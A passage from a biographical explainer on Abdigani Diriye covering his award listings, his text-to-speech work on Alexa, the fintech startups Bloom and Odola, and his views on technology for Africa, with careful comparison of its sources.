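MIT Technology Review's *35 Innovators Under 35 2017* (2017) lists Zhenan Bao, a professor of chemical engineering at Stanford University, among the judges. The magazine put Diriye in its "Visionaries" category, for people who want to make things better "in a dramatic way". IBM's announcement began with his credit-scoring system, but the magazine's profile was almost entirely about Innovate Ventures. The accelerator had finished only one cohort when the profile appeared, so the magazine was probably recognizing its promise more than its results.

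### Later lists

Quartz put Diriye on its 2018 list of 30 African innovators for training and investing in young Somali entrepreneurs. It said it wanted people driven to make an impact on their communities and countries, but did not explain how it chose among them. His entry ends with a remark about laying the foundation for a vibrant economy. He had already made the remark in Dahir's 2016 article for Quartz, so the editors may have relied partly on their earlier coverage.

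Institut Choiseul, a Paris think tank, publishes an annual list of African economic leaders aged 40 or under. It consults experts on the continent, and for the 2021 edition it scored candidates on criteria such as reputation, skills, influence and leadership, according to African Business' *Institut Choiseul* (2022). By 2025 its published criteria also included the turnover and headcount of the candidate's organization, which would tend to favour the heads of large companies. Diriye said in January 2021 that he was excited to see the institute beginning to include scientists.

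Sources disagree about which of these lists included him. Diriye thanked the institute on January 4, 2021 for a place on its 2020 list. Koba calls that a list of 100, but Amazon Science calls it a top 200. The larger number is more likely to be right, since Amazon was his employer and had no reason to understate the honour. However, African Business dates the second list of 100 names to the 2021 edition, so this isn't certain. He was not in the 2021 top 100.

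The alumni pages of Choiseul Africa's *Choiseul 100 Africa* (2025) list him as a laureate for 2023–2024 but not for 2020, and they do not distinguish the top 100 from the second list. The omission is weak evidence against a 2020 listing, because the same pages list Adetoye Aguessy, who ranked 47th in 2021, only for 2024. The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering's *Dr Abdigani Diriye* places him in the top 100 for 2023. He was probably on the second list in 2020, in the top 100 in 2023, and on one of the two lists in 2024.

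The same profile lists him as a World Economic Forum Young Global Leader, a title the Forum gives to leaders under 40. His profile on the Forum's website also lists an "NSF Fellowship", presumably from the US National Science Foundation. Neither profile gives a year for either award.

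## What has he done since IBM, and what does he say technology can do for Africa?

Diriye moved from IBM to Amazon in 2019 and left in 2021, according to Koba. He has since co-founded two financial-services startups. The first, Bloom, set out to help people in Sudan save in dollars, and he is no longer with the company. The second, Odola, opened to customers in the United States on November 24, 2026.

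### Alexa's voice

At Amazon he was a research manager in the British part of the team that works on text-to-speech for Alexa, the company's voice assistant. After other programs have worked out what the user said and how to reply, text-to-speech reads the reply aloud.

Older systems either strung together very short snippets of recorded speech or generated speech from statistical models, as Amazon Science's *Training Speech Synthesizers on Data from Multiple Speakers Improves Performance, Stability* explains. Alexa and other assistants then began moving to neural networks, which learn to speak from large collections of recordings. A neural system of that period typically worked in three stages:

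1. It turned the text into sounds. It first wrote out numbers and abbreviations, so that "Dr" became "doctor" before a surname but "drive" in an address, and then converted the words into phonemes, the units of sound in a language.
2. A neural network turned the phonemes into an acoustic representation, usually a spectrogram, which records how much energy speech has at each frequency from moment to moment. This stage largely settled the rhythm and intonation.
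3. A second program, the vocoder, turned the spectrogram into a waveform, the string of numbers that a loudspeaker plays.

A typical spectrogram has 80 frequency bands and 80 time steps a second, so two seconds of speech take 12,800 numbers. The waveform for the same two seconds, at 24,000 samples a second, takes 48,000. The vocoder therefore has to supply a lot of detail the spectrogram leaves out, and a poor one makes a well-spoken sentence sound buzzy or muffled.

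Amazon Science said the models Diriye's team used made Alexa sound more natural and let it change speaking style to suit the interaction, but it did not name particular projects. One such style, from Amazon's text-to-speech team, is a slower, more expressive voice for Reading Sidekick, a feature in which children take turns reading with Alexa. Expressive speech varies more than neutral speech, so a model trained on it is more likely to stop suddenly or produce a harsh inflection, according to Amazon Science's *How to build highly expressive speech models*.

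His World Economic Forum profile says he led the development and deployment of machine-learning systems and "voice technologies to millions of people in the Middle East and Africa". That sentence covers his time at Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon together, so it does not show which work he did where. Amazon did work on Arabic. In *Amazon Alexa Text-to-Speech*, an undated account, the freelancer Al Alawi describes recording many hours of Arabic speech to train Alexa's voice, but does not mention Diriye.

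The profile may be combining an Arabic version of Alexa with IBM's credit scoring in East Africa. It is unclear whether his own team at Amazon worked on Arabic or any African language.

### Bloom

Ahmed Ismail, a Sudanese former investment banker, and Youcef Oudjidane, an Algerian venture investor, started Bloom in 2021 after looking for financial technology companies to invest in. They recruited Khalid Keenan, a former Goldman Sachs engineer, to run the technology, and Diriye to be chief product officer, according to TechCabal's *Sudan's first YC-backed founders want to build more than startups*. Y Combinator, the American startup accelerator, accepted the four before they had a product.

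The Sudanese pound was losing value quickly, and banks in Khartoum had limited withdrawals to as little as $11 a day. Bloom aimed to let people save in dollars and spend in pounds. If the pound lost half its value against the dollar, $100 worth of savings in pounds would fall to $50, while a dollar account would still hold $100.

Bloom offered accounts without fees, debit cards and free transfers from several countries with large Sudanese communities. Over 40,000 people joined its waiting list in two weeks, though not all of them would necessarily have trusted it with their savings. In July 2022 the company announced $6.5 million in seed funding from investors including Visa and Y Combinator, PYMNTS reported.

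Bloom later renamed itself Elevate and switched to serving remote workers in other countries who earn in dollars. Launch Base Africa's *Sudanese Fintech Startup Elevate Escapes Unrest, Lands $5M for Global Play* (2024) put its total funding at $10 million. By then Keenan and Oudjidane were running it, and over 150,000 people had signed up in its new markets, according to Techpoint Africa's *Elevate secures $5 million in PreSeries A to expand into South Africa*. That growth came from a different product in different countries, so it is weak evidence of whether the original plan for Sudan would have worked.

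*US based USD accounts for non-US residents*, a page by the recruiter Standout, says Diriye left after political upheaval in Sudan. The timing makes sense, but the page is not very reliable. It also lists experience at Goldman Sachs, which TechCabal attributes to Keenan, and at Meta, which neither his World Economic Forum profile nor his Queen Elizabeth Prize profile mentions, though both also leave out Bloom.

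### Odola

Diriye co-founded Odola with Ismail Ahmed, a different person from Ahmed Ismail of Bloom. Ahmed grew up in Hargeisa and in 2010 founded WorldRemit, which lets migrants send money abroad online. Investors valued its parent group at $5 billion in 2021. As a student in Britain, he picked fruit in Kent and sent part of his wages to relatives in a refugee camp in Ethiopia, according to *WorldRemit Founder Ismail Ahmed Launches Odola to Transform Immigrant Banking* (Saxafi Media, 2026).

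Odola is for people in his former position who live in the United States. Ahmed wants it to handle both the money migrants send home and expenses such as rent. PYMNTS's *WorldRemit Founder Launching Migrant-Focused FinTech Odola* (2026) puts the money migrants send home worldwide at $1 trillion a year. Customers receive their wages into an Odola account, spend with a Visa debit card and send money abroad from the same app. A dashboard shows what they have spent, what they have sent and how much is left.

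Odola's users can also get their wages up to two days early. Apps usually do this by crediting a salary as soon as the employer's payment instruction arrives, often a day or two before the money is due. If Odola does the same, it takes much less risk than a lender, because the wages are already on their way, and it would have little need for the kind of credit score Diriye's team built at IBM.

Odola's next product, planned within months, is a secured charge card that would let customers build a US credit history through regular spending. Customers normally put down a deposit for a secured card, which the company can keep if they don't pay, and Odola says they will clear the balance every month. The card would help people acquire a credit history rather than work around a missing one, as IBM's system did. This takes longer, but the history is useful with any lender that checks it. Odola also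 plans to add investment products in 2027. XOL Africa's *WorldRemit founder launches $5mn-backed US fintech targeting African diaspora* (2026) describes Odola as a company for Africans abroad, though it offers its services to migrants more broadly.

Lead Bank, an American bank, provides Odola's accounts and issues its card. Odola itself is not a bank. In 2025, Diriye's World Economic Forum profile called it a "neobank", a common word for an app-based bank, but the current version calls it a fintech. The distinction matters to customers because US deposit insurance covers the failure of a bank but not of a technology company that works with one.

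Sources differ on who has funded Odola. Bacudo (2026), in *WorldRemit founder Ismail Ahmed launches Odola, a US fintech*, reports that Ahmed said he had put in an initial $5 million of his own money and that he intends to invest more. Musoba (2026), in *CEO Weekends*, likewise describes the company as his $5 million bet. Diriye's profile at the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering calls Odola "venture capital backed" but names no investor. Both accounts could be true if a fund has invested without announcing it.

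In his main public comment at the launch, Diriye said of AI, "We built Odola with it from the first line of code," and added that everyone at the company uses it. The founders say Odola has no layers of middle management, and that the people in charge of areas such as engineering and compliance work directly with AI tools. Diriye argued that this lets Odola stay small and move fast, and that customers will get lower fees, better service and new products sooner.

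The argument about fees is plausible but incomplete, because staff are only one of a payments company's costs. It also has to pay its partner bank and whoever hands over the cash abroad. Saxafi Media adds that a company handling deposits and international payments needs robust compliance, security and customer support, and that Odola has yet to show its lean structure can provide them as it grows. Odola had been open for less than two weeks in early December 2026.

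### Judging and advisory work

Diriye's two profiles list an executive MBA from INSEAD, a business school based in France, without giving a year. He is a judge for the Queen Elizabeth Prize, an international engineering award, though his page there gives no start date. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he also sits on programme committees, which choose the papers for research conferences, for SIGIR and CHIIR, both on information retrieval, and RecSys, on recommender systems. He has therefore kept some connection with the subject of his doctorate.

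According to Koba, he also served on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Innovation Ecosystems, a group of outside experts who discuss the subject, from August 2018 to November 2019. His membership shows that the Forum valued his experience with startups, but it doesn't show what he contributed.

### Assistants in local languages

Diriye gave his fullest public account of what technology could do for Africa in an interview with Amazon Science around January 2021. He singled out education, finance and delivery, and pointed out that Amazon was working on similar problems. Amazon was his employer, so one would not expect him to dwell on the drawbacks on its website.

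On education, he argued that a child who can ask a smart assistant a question in her own language and get an answer has access to the same information as a child in Europe or America. He had done related work at IBM, where he co-wrote the paper on a customer-service agent for English and Swahili.

Speech lets the child use the assistant without reading well or knowing English or French, the languages of much of what is online. But she still needs a device and a connection, and the assistant has to recognize words spoken in her accent and answer correctly. If it was trained mostly on English text, it may answer questions about European history better than questions about her own district.

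Somali would be a hard test of his argument, because a neural voice needs many hours of clean recordings and companies have less commercial reason to pay for them in Somali than in Spanish. One way to save money is to use a voice recorded in one language to generate speech in another. But Amazon's *Improving quality and robustness in LLM-based text-to-speech systems* (2026) describes how, in many systems, the original speaker's accent carries over into the new language. The newer systems it discusses build on large language models and generate speech one small unit at a time without first setting how long each sound should last, so they can repeat themselves, cut off early or pronounce a word inconsistently.

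Amazon was working on all of these faults in April 2026, and its example was English to French, two languages with plenty of recordings. This suggests that making assistants speak well was still difficult five years after the interview, but it does not measure how well any assistant handles Somali. Diriye described a benefit that would follow once such assistants existed, and did not say when that would be.

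### Finance without records

Diriye's case for financial technology starts with the shortage of data about people and businesses. NEF's profile says he sees access to financial services as one of the challenges to Africa's development, and thinks this shortage and poor infrastructure make it worse.

In the Amazon interview he added a second barrier, proof of identity. He said more than 2 billion people cannot get services such as credit, savings accounts and insurance because they have no credit score or cannot pass a "know your customer" check, in which a bank verifies who someone is. The two barriers need different remedies, because a phone-based credit score does not help someone who lacks the papers to open an account.

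NEF's profile puts the possible gain at up to $400 billion, or about 12% of GDP, but gives no source or year for the estimate. If $400 billion is 12% of GDP, the economy would be about $3.3 trillion. Africa's was well under $3 trillion when NEF published the profile, so the estimate is probably a projection for a later year. It is also hard to see how credit profiles alone could add that much, given the mixed record of digital lending in Kenya.

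His example of success was M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service. He said over 40 million people in Kenya used it, some of them without bank accounts. That figure is probably too high for Kenya alone, which had about 47.6 million people, including children, in its 2019 census. It is closer to M-Pesa's total across all its countries at the time. He also called M-Pesa a digital currency, but its balances are in ordinary Kenyan shillings. Neither error affects his main point, that an African country had found its own way to bring people without bank accounts into the financial system.

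### Drones

Diriye noted that Africa is larger than the United States, China, India and Mexico combined and that much of it has poor infrastructure, so he expected drones to play a growing part in delivering goods and services there. He cited Rwanda, where a hospital could order blood for transfusions and receive it by drone within an hour.

Blood is close to an ideal cargo for a drone. A unit weighs about half a kilogram, it spoils, and a patient may die waiting for it, so a hospital can justify a high price per delivery. A sack of maize or a refrigerator is much heavier and rarely as urgent. The Rwandan example supports using drones for urgent medical supplies, but does not show that they could make up for bad roads more generally.

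### Privacy and bias

In these two sources, Diriye comes closest to a statement on privacy in his Einstein Challenge at NEF, which mentions using data securely. He does not explain there who would control the data or what a lender should be forbidden to do with it. The 2019 paper on bias in financial data deals with both subjects more directly, but it is a technical study, not a statement of his views.
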